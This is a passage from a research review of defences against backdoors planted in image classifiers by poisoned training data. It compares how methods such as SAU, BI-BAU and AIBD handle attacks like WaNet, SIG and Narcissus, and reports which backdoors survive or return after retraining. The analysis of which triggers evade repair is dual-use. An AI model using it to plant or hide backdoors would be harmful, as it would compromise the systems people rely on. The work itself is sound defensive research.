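| None | 99.71 / 93.73 | 99.54 / 92.20 | 98.95 / 94.23 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 49.34 / 89.88 | 24.96 / 33.81 | 59.39 / 84.20 |
| FT-SAM | 2.02 / 92.86 | 6.46 / 90.25 | 34.09 / 94.57 |
| SAU | 1.14 / 89.96 | 2.59 / 88.15 | 0.09 / 92.85 |
| Latent reconstruction | 2.43 / 92.24 | 1.73 / 89.40 | 2.39 / 93.94 |

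The method kept between one and two points more accuracy than SAU, but its ASR was usually slightly higher. Its weakest result on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 was against BadNets, the simplest attack, which still worked on 10.88% of images. FT-SAM had slightly better accuracy and ASR on the same network without locating backdoor features, but it failed on several GTSRB models.

The method assumes a single target class, which Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If two of CIFAR-10's ten classes had equally short shifts, the test would miss both. They would each score exactly $-2.0$ if the other eight shifts were all the same length, and closer to zero if those lengths varied.

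### Can a defender separate the backdoor from ordinary features?

All four methods require backdoor features to be separable from ordinary ones, but each requires a different kind of separation. Feature map pruning needs the backdoor to be confined to a few channels that the network can do without. Weight masking allows both kinds of feature to share a channel, as long as they depend on different weights. The polarizer only needs some linear mixture of channels that removes the backdoor features and keeps the ordinary ones. Latent reconstruction needs the trigger to shift most images' features in roughly the same direction.

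Some of these results are evidence against a strict separation between backdoor and normal features. The 18-point loss on the small VGG network suggests that its channels served both the backdoor and normal classification. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they inserted their filter in earlier layers, and that the defence worked better deeper in the network, where features are more distinct. Iwahana and colleagues report that earlier methods for finding backdoor neurons often disagree with the measured trigger-activated changes. They also tried pruning with their own, more accurate estimate, and found that fine-tuning worked better. Locating the backdoor may therefore be useful even when pruning is not the best repair.

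Huang and Bu argue that the channel is the right unit, and attribute their advantage over Adversarial Neuron Pruning to working on feature maps instead of single neurons. That explanation is doubtful because, as Chai and Chen point out, Adversarial Neuron Pruning also removes whole channels in networks with batch normalisation, including those in these tests. Any real advantage must come from how the two methods choose channels or from the fine-tuning afterwards. To handle shared channels, Chai and Chen work with single weights, which reduced the loss on the small VGG network to about 3 points.

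Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified classifier, each class has a linear projection of the features after which the prediction no longer correlates with whether an image carries the trigger. The proof requires every input to keep distinct features, so the trigger must not completely overwrite the image's content. Removing the correlation does not guarantee correct labels, because the projection could also discard useful information. The proof also does not show that a defender can find such a projection from clean images and adversarial examples.

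They also tested Adap-Blend, an attack that Qi and colleagues designed to make triggered and clean images hard to tell apart by their features. On GTSRB, the two class-conditional variants with a shared filter reduced its ASR from 79.31% to zero, with at most a slight loss of accuracy. Fine-Pruning reduced it to 0.42% on the same model, so this result is weaker support than it seems. Attacks whose features overlap with those of the target class, such as SIG, Refool and Narcissus, would be a harder test, but none of the four papers includes them in its main experiments.

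## Whether adversarial and triggered inputs use the same features

Mu and colleagues argue that their repair works because, in a backdoored model, adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons. If they are right, training on almost any adversarial example should weaken the backdoor; otherwise, it may only make the model more robust in general.

### Distances in the last convolutional layer

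To test their explanation, Mu and colleagues sampled 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared triggered images with two sets of adversarial examples, one made on the backdoored model and one on a clean model. They used the output of the last convolutional layer as the features and measured the Euclidean distance from the triggered images to each set.

| Attack | Distance to the clean model's adversarial examples | Distance to the backdoored model's adversarial examples | Reduction |
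|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 | 67% |
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 | 42% |
| Blended | 124.22 | 75.09 | 40% |
| Input-Aware | 40.42 | 28.66 | 29% |

The backdoored model's adversarial examples were closer to the triggered images in every row, though by very different amounts. Each network has its own scale of activations, so distances can't be compared across attacks. Mu and colleagues also don't report the distance between triggered images and ordinary images of the target class, which would help show whether 15.85 is small.

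The paper does not specify which network computed the features of the adversarial examples made for the clean network, and either choice causes a problem. If it was the clean network, the distance compares channels from two separately trained networks, which need not correspond. If it was the backdoored network, many of these examples may not have fooled it, because adversarial examples often fail on networks they were not made for. The comparison would then be partly between images that the network misclassifies and images that it classifies correctly.

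Mu and colleagues also plotted the features with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep close neighbours together. Many of the adversarial examples lay in a band near the triggered images. Clean images of the target class, plane, were in the same region, so the plot may only show that the network gives similar features to everything it classifies as a plane.

Mu and colleagues cite some independent support for their view. Shan and colleagues planted backdoor-like "trapdoors" in networks to detect adversarial examples, and found that a trapdoor could make those examples resemble it in feature space.

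### What the linear theorem proves

Mu and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear classifiers, which compute each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. The best small perturbation for changing one class into another points in the direction of the difference between their weights. If the difference for turning "dog" into "plane" has a component of 3 along the trigger and 4 along ordinary image directions, the best perturbation points in the direction $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so its component along the trigger is $3/5$, or 60%, of its length.

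The theorem gives a lower limit for this share. Mu and colleagues define the quantities in their supplement:

- $K$ is the number of classes.
- $P$ is the trigger, a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to an image. It is perpendicular to all clean images, which have length 1.
- $\ell$ is the number of training images, all from the target class, to which the attacker adds the trigger.
- $\tau$ is the margin, the smallest amount by which the clean classifier scores the right class above any other.
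- $r$ is the adversarial perturbation, and $r_\perp$ is its component along $P$.

If the margin is large enough and the perturbation small enough, then

$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2\,\ell^2|P|^4+\Big(\ell|P|^2+\dfrac{2K}{e^{\tau}+K}\Big)^2}} .$$

(The main paper has $\sqrt2K$ where the supplement has $2K$.)

With ten classes, 50 triggered images, a trigger of length 0.2 and a margin of 5, $\ell|P|^2=50\times0.04=2$ and $2K/(e^5+K)=20/158.4=0.126$. The bound is $0.828/\sqrt{0.828^2+2.126^2}=0.36$, so at least 36% of the perturbation's length lies along the trigger.

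Mu and colleagues conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the theorem does not show this. Even with a huge margin, its lower bound on the cosine similarity between the two never exceeds 0.383, which allows an angle of 67.5°. The true similarity may be higher.

The search in the proof also differs from the one in the experiments. In the proof, a single perturbation must move all the images to the target class, whereas the experiments run a separate, untargeted search for each image. The theorem therefore assumes that the search aims at the target label, and doesn't explain why an untargeted search would reach it.

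The proof also seems to contain an error. The training loss is an average over $n$ images, but the proof omits the factor $1/n$ from the effect of the trigger. Restoring that factor changes $\ell$ to $\ell/n$, the fraction of training images that carry the trigger. If the 50 images were 1% of the training data, the guaranteed share in the example would fall from 36% to about 0.1%.

### Reaching the same label by different routes

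Niu and colleagues attribute the short distances to both kinds of input moving towards the target class. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the case for shared neurons. The last convolutional layer feeds the classifier, so two images that the network classifies as planes should have similar features there, even if earlier layers processed them differently.

Suppose the last layer has three features, which stand for dog, cat and plane. A triggered picture of a dog has the values $(1,0,6)$ because an earlier neuron detected the trigger. An adversarial example has the same values because other earlier neurons detected wing-like texture. The distance between the two in the last layer is zero, although they activated different earlier neurons. An adversarial example that the network classifies as a cat has the values $(1,6,0)$ and is about 8.5 away from the triggered picture.

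A change in the labels alone can then shorten the average distance. If a clean model's adversarial examples are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, and those outside the target class are all 8.5 away, the average distance is $\tfrac89\times8.5=7.5$. If a backdoored model assigns 40% of its examples to the target class, the average falls to $0.6\times8.5=5.1$. This reduction of about a third is larger than the one Mu and colleagues measured for Input-Aware and slightly smaller than those for SIG and Blended. The reduction for WaNet is much larger, but this simplified calculation cannot show how much of it the labels account for.

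The missing control is a set of adversarial examples made on a clean model and aimed at the same class. They cannot exploit the backdoor, because the clean model has none. A researcher could run them through the backdoored model and keep those it also classifies as planes. If adversarial examples made on the backdoored model, and classified by it as planes, were no closer to the triggered images than these, the shared label would be enough to explain the result.

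Adversarial examples could also be compared with clean images of the target class. Zhu and colleagues note in their work on BI-BAU that triggered images tend to form their own cluster, well apart from clean ones. An adversarial example that used the backdoor should lie closer to that cluster than to the clean images of the target class. This comparison would not work for attacks such as Adap-Blend, whose designers tried to remove the separation.

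### Sorting adversarial examples by the label they receive

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* contains the closest published test. The test separates the adversarial examples that receive the target label from the others, and compares both groups with the trigger's effect at every layer.

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one with a list of numbers called a token. An additional summary token gathers information from the patches as it passes through the layers, and the network makes its prediction from this token. The researchers took backdoored models with 12 layers from BackdoorBench and gave each one pairs of clean and triggered images. If $z^l(x)$ is the list of activations for image $x$ at layer $l$, and $g(x)$ is the same image with the trigger, the trigger's direction is the average difference

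$$r^l=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z^l\big(g(x_i)\big)-z^l(x_i)\Big).$$

They first checked that this direction controls the backdoor. In 33 models with a working backdoor, adding the direction to every token at one well-chosen layer made the models classify an average of 93.7% of clean images as the target class. Removing the direction from the weights lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The Blended attack on CIFAR-100 was the only one that still worked after the removal. This is much stronger evidence than a distance between features, because changing the direction changed the model's behaviour.

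They then ran a five-step untargeted search from clean images, with a budget of $8/255$ per pixel. For each adversarial example, they measured how far the change in the summary token pointed along the trigger's direction:

$$\cos\Big(z^l(x+\delta)-z^l(x),\;r^l\Big).$$

A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite. For example, if the trigger's direction is $(0,3)$, an adversarial change of $(1,2)$ scores 0.89 and a change of $(3,0.5)$ scores 0.16.

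The results depended on the attack. In CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoning, examples with the target label scored higher than the rest from the middle layers onwards for WaNet and for BPP, an attack whose trigger reduces the number of colour levels. For BadNets, they scored higher only in the final layers, and by a smaller margin. The researchers attribute most of that late difference to the label itself, which is the problem with measuring only the last layer. Most other attacks resembled BadNets, although on Tiny ImageNet the search also exploited the SSBA backdoor.

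The researchers suggest that a search with a small budget can imitate a faint trigger but not a visible patch. That fits the limits on the search, but the result could also come from measuring the summary token instead of the patch tokens. In the same study, information about fixed triggers such as BadNets reached the summary token later than information about WaNet, BPP or SSBA. In the middle layers, the summary token may therefore contain little trace of a BadNets patch even when the patch is present. Low scores at those layers do not rule out that the search activated the backdoor in the patch tokens.

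The scores for WaNet and BPP are the best evidence so far that some adversarial examples activate the backdoor, because they come from the middle layers, where the final label has less influence. A control on a clean model would make this evidence stronger. The trigger's direction at those layers may already include ordinary features of the target class, in which case any example moving toward that class would score higher, whether or not it activated the backdoor.

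The second group also mixes examples that receive some other wrong label with examples that the model still classifies correctly. The test therefore cannot show how much the correctly classified examples have in common with triggered images.

The target label was often rare among the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, an even spread over the 100 classes would give each about 1%. The target class received 0.2% of the examples for Blended, 0.6% to 0.8% for Trojan, and 1.9% to 4.1% for WaNet, depending on the poisoning rate. Where its share was higher, other classes often received similar shares.

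On CIFAR-10 the pattern was closer to what Mu and colleagues found, and the researchers conclude that the bias towards the target label is mostly limited to datasets with few classes. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because Mu and colleagues also found the bias on GTSRB, which has 43 classes. Mu and colleagues used convolutional networks and adjusted the perturbation for each attack, and either difference could have affected the results.

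### Starting the search from triggered images

A search that starts from a triggered image gives a more consistent result. The same researchers ran 15 steps from triggered images, and in most of their tests the model gave 20% to 50% of the resulting images their original label. In the later layers, the search moved the activations strongly against the trigger's direction for every attack. The cosine was often below −0.5 even when the model assigned the image to another wrong class. The search therefore seems to switch the backdoor off first, leaving the rest of the image to determine the label.

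Yin and colleagues had found the same behaviour in convolutional networks. They suggest that the search takes longer from triggered images because the backdoored model is very confident about them, so the gradient is small and each step achieves less.

Switching a backdoor off may be much easier than switching it on. Suppose a hidden neuron adds $12\max(0,\,t-0.4)$ to the "plane" score, where $t$ is the brightness of the trigger pixel. In a triggered image with $t=1$, the neuron adds 7.2, and darkening the pixel by 0.1 lowers this by 1.2. An adversarial search can follow this gradient to weaken the backdoor. In a clean image with $t=0$, the neuron adds nothing and the gradient for that pixel is zero. A search limited to changes of 0.1 also could not reach the threshold of 0.4. In a linear classifier, by contrast, the trigger pixel affects the score at any brightness.

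Yin and colleagues avoid the harder search from clean images because their defender has the poisoned training data, and so already has triggered images to start from. Their method, Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense (AIBD), has to find out which images they are:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including the poisoned images.
2. Run the search from every training image. Record how many steps it takes to change the predicted class, and which class the image reaches.
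3. Adjust the step counts to give more weight to images with a small gradient, which widens the gap between poisoned and clean images.
4. Flag the 20% of images with the highest scores, replace their labels with the classes that the search reached, and retrain.
5. If clean accuracy is well below that of the first model, flag two percentage points fewer and try again. Stop when accuracy has recovered.

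Step 5 estimates the poisoning rate, which the defender does not know. Flagging too many images gives clean ones false labels and lowers accuracy. If too few are flagged, poisoned images remain in the data, and the defender would not notice because they cannot measure the attack success rate. Yin and colleagues therefore flag the largest share of images at which accuracy is stable.

AIBD was tested on six attacks with 10% poisoning. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.73% to 0.33%, while accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.0%. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 99.62% to 0.08%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method worked less well when only 1% of the images carried the trigger, because the backdoor was weaker and the poisoned images were harder to tell from clean ones.

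The new labels contribute less to this success than the method's design suggests. Yin and colleagues compared three ways of treating the flagged CIFAR-10 images:

| Treatment of the flagged images | Average ASR (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the loss on their existing labels | 2.77 | 78.52 |
| Give them random labels | 1.26 | 83.24 |
| Give them the labels that the search reached | 0.33 | 84.99 |

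Random labels removed nearly as much of the backdoor as the labels from the search did, so most of the benefit comes from finding the poisoned images and breaking their link to the target label. The labels from the search mainly improved accuracy.

The results on SIG support the same point. SIG poisons only images that belong to the target class. The adversarial search stops only when the model predicts a different class, so the new label is wrong whenever the model had classified the image correctly. AIBD still reduced SIG's ASR to 0.33%, and using random labels reduced it to 0.27%.

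### What each kind of example can teach the model

How an adversarial example affects a repair depends on the features the example activates and on the training loss. In the table below, the target label is "plane" and a search has altered a picture of a dog in three ways. The repair has just begun, so the model under repair still gives the same probabilities as the backdoored model. Each cell gives the loss and what a training step would do. The last column uses the two loss terms that Zhu and colleagues apply to altered images when training the neural polarizer. Here the two terms have equal weights, and "plane" is the guessed target.

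| Probabilities for plane, dog, cat | Training on the true label | SAU's unlearning loss | Neural polarizer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.90: make "dog" more likely | 1.61: make "plane" less likely | 5.12: do both |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 1.90: make "dog" more likely | 1.61: make "cat" less likely | 3.56: mainly make "dog" more likely and "cat" less likely |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.36: make the model surer of "dog" | 0: no effect | 0.80: make the model surer of "dog" |

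Training on the true label and SAU each give the first two pictures the same loss, regardless of whether the backdoor caused the error. Training on the first picture weakens the backdoor only if the picture activates backdoor features. Training on the second may also weaken it if the picture activates some of those features when the network classifies it as "cat".

The methods differ more clearly on the third picture. The backdoored model still classifies it correctly, so it cannot be a working substitute for the trigger. Even so, true-label training uses it to make the network more confident under small changes to the input, as in ordinary robustness training, but SAU, the method of Wei and colleagues, does not use it.

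Such pictures are rare at the start of a repair, because almost every adversarial example fools the backdoored model. They become common as the model grows more robust, if the method keeps searching for new adversarial examples against the model being repaired. To test directly what each group contributes, researchers could repair copies of one backdoored model, using a different group for each copy and the same number of examples, and then compare ASR and robust accuracy.

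The existing experiments sort adversarial examples by the class the search aims at. In the neural polarizer test, only examples aimed at the attacker's target removed the backdoor steadily, which suggests that only some adversarial examples are useful. But the polarizer is a filter in one layer and has much less freedom to change than a whole network, so the result may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

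Iwahana and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. Their repair normally uses the shift in features that leads to the suspected target class, but in one experiment they used the shift for a random class at each training step. The ASR usually fell about as far as it did with the normal repair, although accuracy was lower. The two exceptions were the Input-Aware attack on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR was still 17.26%, and the Blended attack on GTSRB, where it was still 20.23%.

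The random choice sometimes picks the target class, so these results do not show that shifts towards the wrong classes can remove a backdoor. This happens in about one step in 10 on CIFAR-10, one in 43 on GTSRB and one in 200 on Tiny ImageNet. Both failures occurred on the datasets where the target class is picked least often, as expected if shifts towards that class cause most of the removal. Leaving the target class out of the random choice would show whether shifts towards the wrong classes can remove a backdoor on their own.

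*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor even when the examples used clearly activate it. The researchers searched for alternative triggers, patterns that differ from the attacker's but have the same effect, and fine-tuned the model on correctly labeled images containing them. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended, with both ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

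The proposed explanation is that many patterns can activate a backdoor, so suppressing one leaves the others available. That would explain why a new search succeeds after the repair, but not why the patterns used in the fine-tuning kept working. Their continued success suggests that the fine-tuning was too weak. Neural Cleanse, which also retrains on a substitute pattern, did remove backdoors in its own tests. The new result suggests that activating the right features is not enough to remove a backdoor, but it is poor evidence about which features adversarial examples activate.

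### When adversarial training creates its own trigger

Adversarial training can also produce something like a backdoor in a model that never had one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, studied a version of adversarial training that saves time by finding each perturbation in a single gradient step. Sometimes a model trained this way learns to resist single-step attacks but suddenly loses its resistance to attacks that use more steps. In one CIFAR-10 test, the final model correctly classified 76.62% of single-step adversarial examples and none of the ten-step ones.

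Zhao and colleagues argue that the failed model has developed a separate pathway that responds to the perturbation itself. They compared the directions of the perturbations for images of different classes. Each class had a distinct pattern while training was stable, but the patterns overlapped completely after the failure. From this, they infer that the gradient no longer came mainly from the part of the network that recognises image content.

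They also suspected that the perturbations contained a weak signal for each class, which the network had learned to use like a trigger. To test this, they added a loss term that favours perturbations that differ from the running average for their class. With this term, the failure did not occur, and the final model correctly classified 33.99% of the ten-step examples.

A planted backdoor's trigger leads the model to a class that the attacker chose, whereas these perturbations help the model find the image's true class. Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on similarities in behaviour and do not show that the two phenomena use the same neurons. Their comparison therefore does not settle whether an adversarial search will find a planted backdoor.

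A repair could also mislead a defender if the network learns to recognise the marks left by the particular search that produced its adversarial training examples. It could then classify those examples correctly without losing the features that the search was supposed to expose. SAU and BI-BAU reduce this risk by using several steps and repeating the search as the model changes. When Progressive Backdoor Erasing has a clean set, it makes its examples only once, so its model could learn to recognise those particular perturbations. Running a new search on the repaired model would show whether this had happened.

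## Which backdoors survive, and whether the others are gone

Even if adversarial examples can activate a backdoor, a repair can fail in two ways. The search may not reach the trigger, so the backdoor keeps working. Or the repair may stop the trigger from working but leave most of what the network learned about it in place. The attack success rate (ASR) detects only the first failure.

### Triggers larger than the perturbation budget

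Wei and colleagues attribute SAU's failure against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet to its perturbation budget of 0.2 per pixel value. The largest change that WaNet's warp makes to any pixel averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU reduced the ASR to 1.02%, and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR stayed at 85.75%.

Two other results on the same Tiny ImageNet model support this explanation. I-BAU, which also searches within a budget, left an ASR of 94.86%. Neural Cleanse, whose pattern can replace a pixel completely, left 0.23%.

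But the size of the trigger cannot be the whole explanation. SAU may be more likely to fail when a trigger exceeds its budget, yet it sometimes succeeds. When Wei and colleagues repaired a VGG19 network instead of a PreAct-ResNet18, SAU reduced WaNet's ASR on Tiny ImageNet to 2.52% with the same budget. On CIFAR-10, they also tried a budget of 0.1, well below WaNet's average of 0.172, and the ASR was still only 3.12%. SAU also removed BadNets patches that exceeded its budget.

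One reason is that the largest pixel change is a poor measure of a warp. Suppose a row of four pixels crosses a sharp edge, with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Shifting the image half a pixel to the right averages each pixel with its left neighbour, which gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Only the third pixel changes, by 0.3. A search limited to changes of 0.2 per pixel can still lower it to 0.6, two thirds of the way. At softer edges, where the shift changes each pixel by 0.2 or less, the search can copy it exactly. The search may therefore be able to reproduce most of the warp even when the largest change exceeds the limit.

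A defender could raise the budget, but larger perturbations can also destroy the content of the picture. With a limit of 0.2 per pixel, a search can turn an object of brightness 0.7 on a background of 0.3 into uniform grey, and with a limit of 0.35 it can do the same to an object of 0.85 on a background of 0.15. Training a network to label a uniformly grey image "dog" doesn't help it recognize dogs. Wei and colleagues tried other search settings only on CIFAR-10, and never with a limit above 0.2, so it is unknown whether a larger budget would have removed WaNet from the Tiny ImageNet model.

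They suggest searching over several kinds of perturbation instead. For example, a search that moves pixels could reproduce a warp with very small movements. Other researchers have tested this idea, but on networks they trained from scratch on poisoned data.

### Adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor when the network is trained from scratch on poisoned data, which, unlike the clean set used for a repair, includes triggered images with the target label.

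In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small patch on some images of the target class and left the labels unchanged. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 48.9%, but also raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 64.1% to 99.9%. On ImageNet, the ASR rose from 3.9% to 65.4%.

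Their explanation is that adversarial training changes which features a network relies on. A normally trained network can recognise the target class partly by faint textures. During adversarial training, small perturbations keep altering these textures, which makes them unreliable. A small perturbation cannot erase a high-contrast patch, so the patch becomes one of the most dependable signs of the target class. Maps of the pixels that most affected each prediction fit this account, showing that the adversarially trained network relied more on features people would recognise.

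A trigger that only removed the blue from a small region fits less well. Weng and colleagues regard it as a fragile feature, yet it also became more effective, with its attack success rate rising from 33.5% to 72.4%. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, preferred a narrower claim, that robust models more readily learn triggers that agree with the image's class.

Repairing a network with a clean set teaches it to give an image its true label despite any pattern that imitates the trigger. If the network is instead trained from scratch on the attacker's data, it learns in every round to associate the real trigger with the target label.

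Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the outcome also depends on the trigger and the kind of perturbation. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. One search for adversarial examples changed pixel values, and another moved pixels slightly. As a control, they used random perturbations that lowered accuracy by about as much as the successful search did. Each cell in the table gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent.

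| Training | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100.00 / 94.82 | 98.47 / 94.50 |
| Adversarial, changing pixel values | about 100 / about 80 | 4.56 / 87.17 |
| Adversarial, moving pixels | 3.03 / 84.21 | backdoor survives |
| Random perturbations | 44.98 / 83.68 | 56.86 / 86.92 |

Pixel values could change by up to 12/255 for BadNets and 4/255 for Blended. Gao and colleagues suggest that moving pixels breaks up a small patch, so the network cannot rely on it. A faint picture spread over the whole image survives small movements but not small changes in colour. WaNet was easy to remove with either search. The random perturbations did much worse at similar accuracy, so the search itself makes a difference.

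These results also narrow the finding of Weng and colleagues, who mainly tested patches against small pixel changes. Gao and colleagues saw the same increase in the attack success rate of BadNets at perturbation budgets up to 12/255. At 16/255 the attack success rate dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

In the 2023 journal version of the paper, Gao, Wu and colleagues added SIG, the attack with faint stripes. Changing pixel values by up to 12/255 removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy at about 78%. Moving pixels did not remove it, and also failed against BadNets when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data with false labels.

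Since a defender does not know the trigger, Gao and colleagues combined the two searches. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but average accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, a version of the Blended attack with a random pattern still worked on 22.88% of images.

A trigger can survive adversarial training even if it resembles an adversarial perturbation. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, an attack whose trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks of three architectures much more robust, but did not lower Grond's attack success rate.

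### Triggers mixed up with ordinary features

SIG, Narcissus and Refool are hard to remove for another reason. Their backdoor features are entangled with clean features, a problem that Zhu and colleagues describe. SIG and Narcissus, for example, add the trigger only to images of the target class, so the network learns the trigger together with that class's ordinary features.

The table gives results from their 2026 comparison, with ASR first and clean accuracy second, both in percent. The BI-BAU column shows the version for an unknown target label.

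| Attack and dataset | Backdoored model | I-BAU | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 99.44 / 88.81 | 93.62 / 85.81 | 35.22 / 82.56 | 0.51 / 78.29 |
| SIG, Tiny ImageNet | 96.14 / 51.80 | 86.19 / 37.75 | 84.90 / 42.56 | 8.50 / 35.70 |
| SIG, GTSRB | 66.12 / 96.81 | 65.48 / 95.96 | 32.38 / 93.74 | 17.88 / 90.27 |
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 99.78 / 91.18 | 99.68 / 88.68 | 10.30 / 85.86 | 2.24 / 82.30 |
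| Narcissus, Tiny ImageNet | 100.00 / 50.68 | 60.26 / 40.86 | 1.30 / 40.54 | 11.80 / 35.80 |
| Refool, CIFAR-10 | 99.30 / 91.25 | 12.30 / 85.06 | 3.10 / 85.31 | 4.10 / 87.24 |
| Refool, Tiny ImageNet | 99.90 / 49.80 | 31.80 / 37.02 | 22.80 / 40.11 | 0.50 / 45.28 |
| Refool, GTSRB | 93.98 / 96.37 | 50.75 / 96.34 | 50.60 / 96.02 | 6.80 / 93.42 |

BI-BAU had by far the lowest ASR on SIG, while I-BAU barely weakened SIG. Zhu and colleagues chose separate settings for these attacks, which also gave BI-BAU an advantage. The other rows are less consistent. SAU did better than BI-BAU on Narcissus in Tiny ImageNet, and slightly better on Refool in CIFAR-10, where Adversarial Neuron Pruning lowered the ASR to 0.70%. Entanglement alone therefore doesn't predict which backdoors will survive.

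The SIG results also seem to contradict the low ASRs that Wei and colleagues reported for I-BAU and SAU in 2023. Their supplementary results help explain the difference. All figures below are for SIG on CIFAR-10.

| Source | Network | Share of training data poisoned | ASR after I-BAU | ASR after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 10% | 1.28% | 1.67% |
| Wei and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet18 | 5% | 5.73% | 0.97% |
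| Wei and colleagues | VGG19 | 10% | 90.89% | 0.11% |
| Wei and colleagues | VGG19 | 5% | 95.20% | 73.47% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 2.5% | 93.62% | 35.22% |

SIG was already hard to remove in some of the 2023 tests. On VGG19, I-BAU failed to remove it at both poisoning ratios, and SAU failed at the lower one.

The 10% tests were probably too easy. At that ratio, every training image of the target class carries the stripes, so the network is never trained on an ordinary picture of a plane labelled "plane". The PreAct-ResNet18 had a clean accuracy of 84.48% at 10% poisoning and 93.64% at 5%. The nine-point gap is close to one class's share of the images, as would be expected if the network recognised few planes without stripes. As Wu and colleagues suggested for a similar attack, fine-tuning on clean images then has a large error to correct, which may weaken the backdoor regardless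 of what the search finds.

The poisoning ratio can't explain everything, because both methods also worked at 5% on the PreAct-ResNet18. Zhu and colleagues poisoned even fewer images, and their target class was cats instead of planes, which may matter because cats are easily confused with dogs. The length of the repair may also differ, since Wei and colleagues ran SAU for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, while Zhu and colleagues compared running times at 20 epochs. Neither paper changes these factors one at a time, so the cause is uncertain.

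Narcissus poisons even fewer images, 0.05% of the training data (25 images on CIFAR-10). The backdoored model still classified 91.18% of clean images correctly, so fine-tuning on clean images is likely to change it little. I-BAU barely weakened the backdoor on CIFAR-10.

When Zhu and colleagues used the real triggers for the repair, the ASR of SIG fell from 99.44% to zero, while accuracy fell from 88.81% to 85.89%. The ASR of Narcissus fell to 0.48%. Someone who has the trigger can therefore separate these backdoors from ordinary features fairly well, so much of the difficulty must lie in finding adversarial examples that can replace the trigger.

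### Whether a low attack success rate means removal

A repaired network can stop responding to a trigger and still contain most of the backdoor. Suppose a hidden neuron outputs $h=1$ when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The "plane" score for a triggered dog is $wh$, and the "dog" score is 4. With $w=7$, the network outputs "plane". A repair that lowers $w$ to 3 makes it output "dog", and the attack success rate falls to zero.

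Suppose someone now trains the network again on a triggered picture labelled "plane", adjusting only $w$. With step size 1, each step raises $w$ by $(1-p)h$, where $p$ is the current probability of "plane". The first step raises $w$ from 3 to 3.73 and the second to 4.30, so the backdoor works again. If the repair had instead removed the hidden neuron's response, $h$ would be zero, so these steps would not change $w$ and the network would have to learn to detect the trigger again.

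Re-activation tests are meant to distinguish these two cases. An evaluator either briefly retrains the purified model on data that include a few triggered images, or leaves the model unchanged and looks for small perturbations that bring back the target label. Min and colleagues introduced both tests, and Zhu and colleagues applied them to ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average ASR in percent. Path-Aware Minimization is a defence that Min and colleagues designed to remove backdoors more deeply.

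| Defence | After the repair | After brief retraining | With new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with the real trigger | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |
| BI-BAU, target known | 3.97 | 16.74 | 6.53 |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49 | 68.33 | 56.19 |
| SAU | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |

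SAU had a lower initial ASR than BTI-DBF and the two defences above it in the table, but its backdoors returned most strongly after retraining. BadNets' ASR rose from 3.00% to 96.90%, and WaNet's from 1.80% to 96.10%. This may be because the model can satisfy SAU's loss just by no longer repeating the old error. A change near the output can achieve this while earlier layers still detect the trigger.

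In the BI-BAU ablation, retraining raised the average ASR from 5.32% to 65.67% in models that had been through ordinary adversarial training. When the terms aimed at the backdoor were added to that training, retraining raised the ASR only from 3.00% to 6.82%. The terms that protect accuracy did not help, as the ASR after retraining was 74.62% with those terms alone.

A model whose weights have moved further may take longer to retrain, even if it still contains part of the backdoor. One of the extra terms directly rewards moving the weights that affect predictions on adversarial examples, so a longer retraining time does not prove that the extra terms removed the backdoor.

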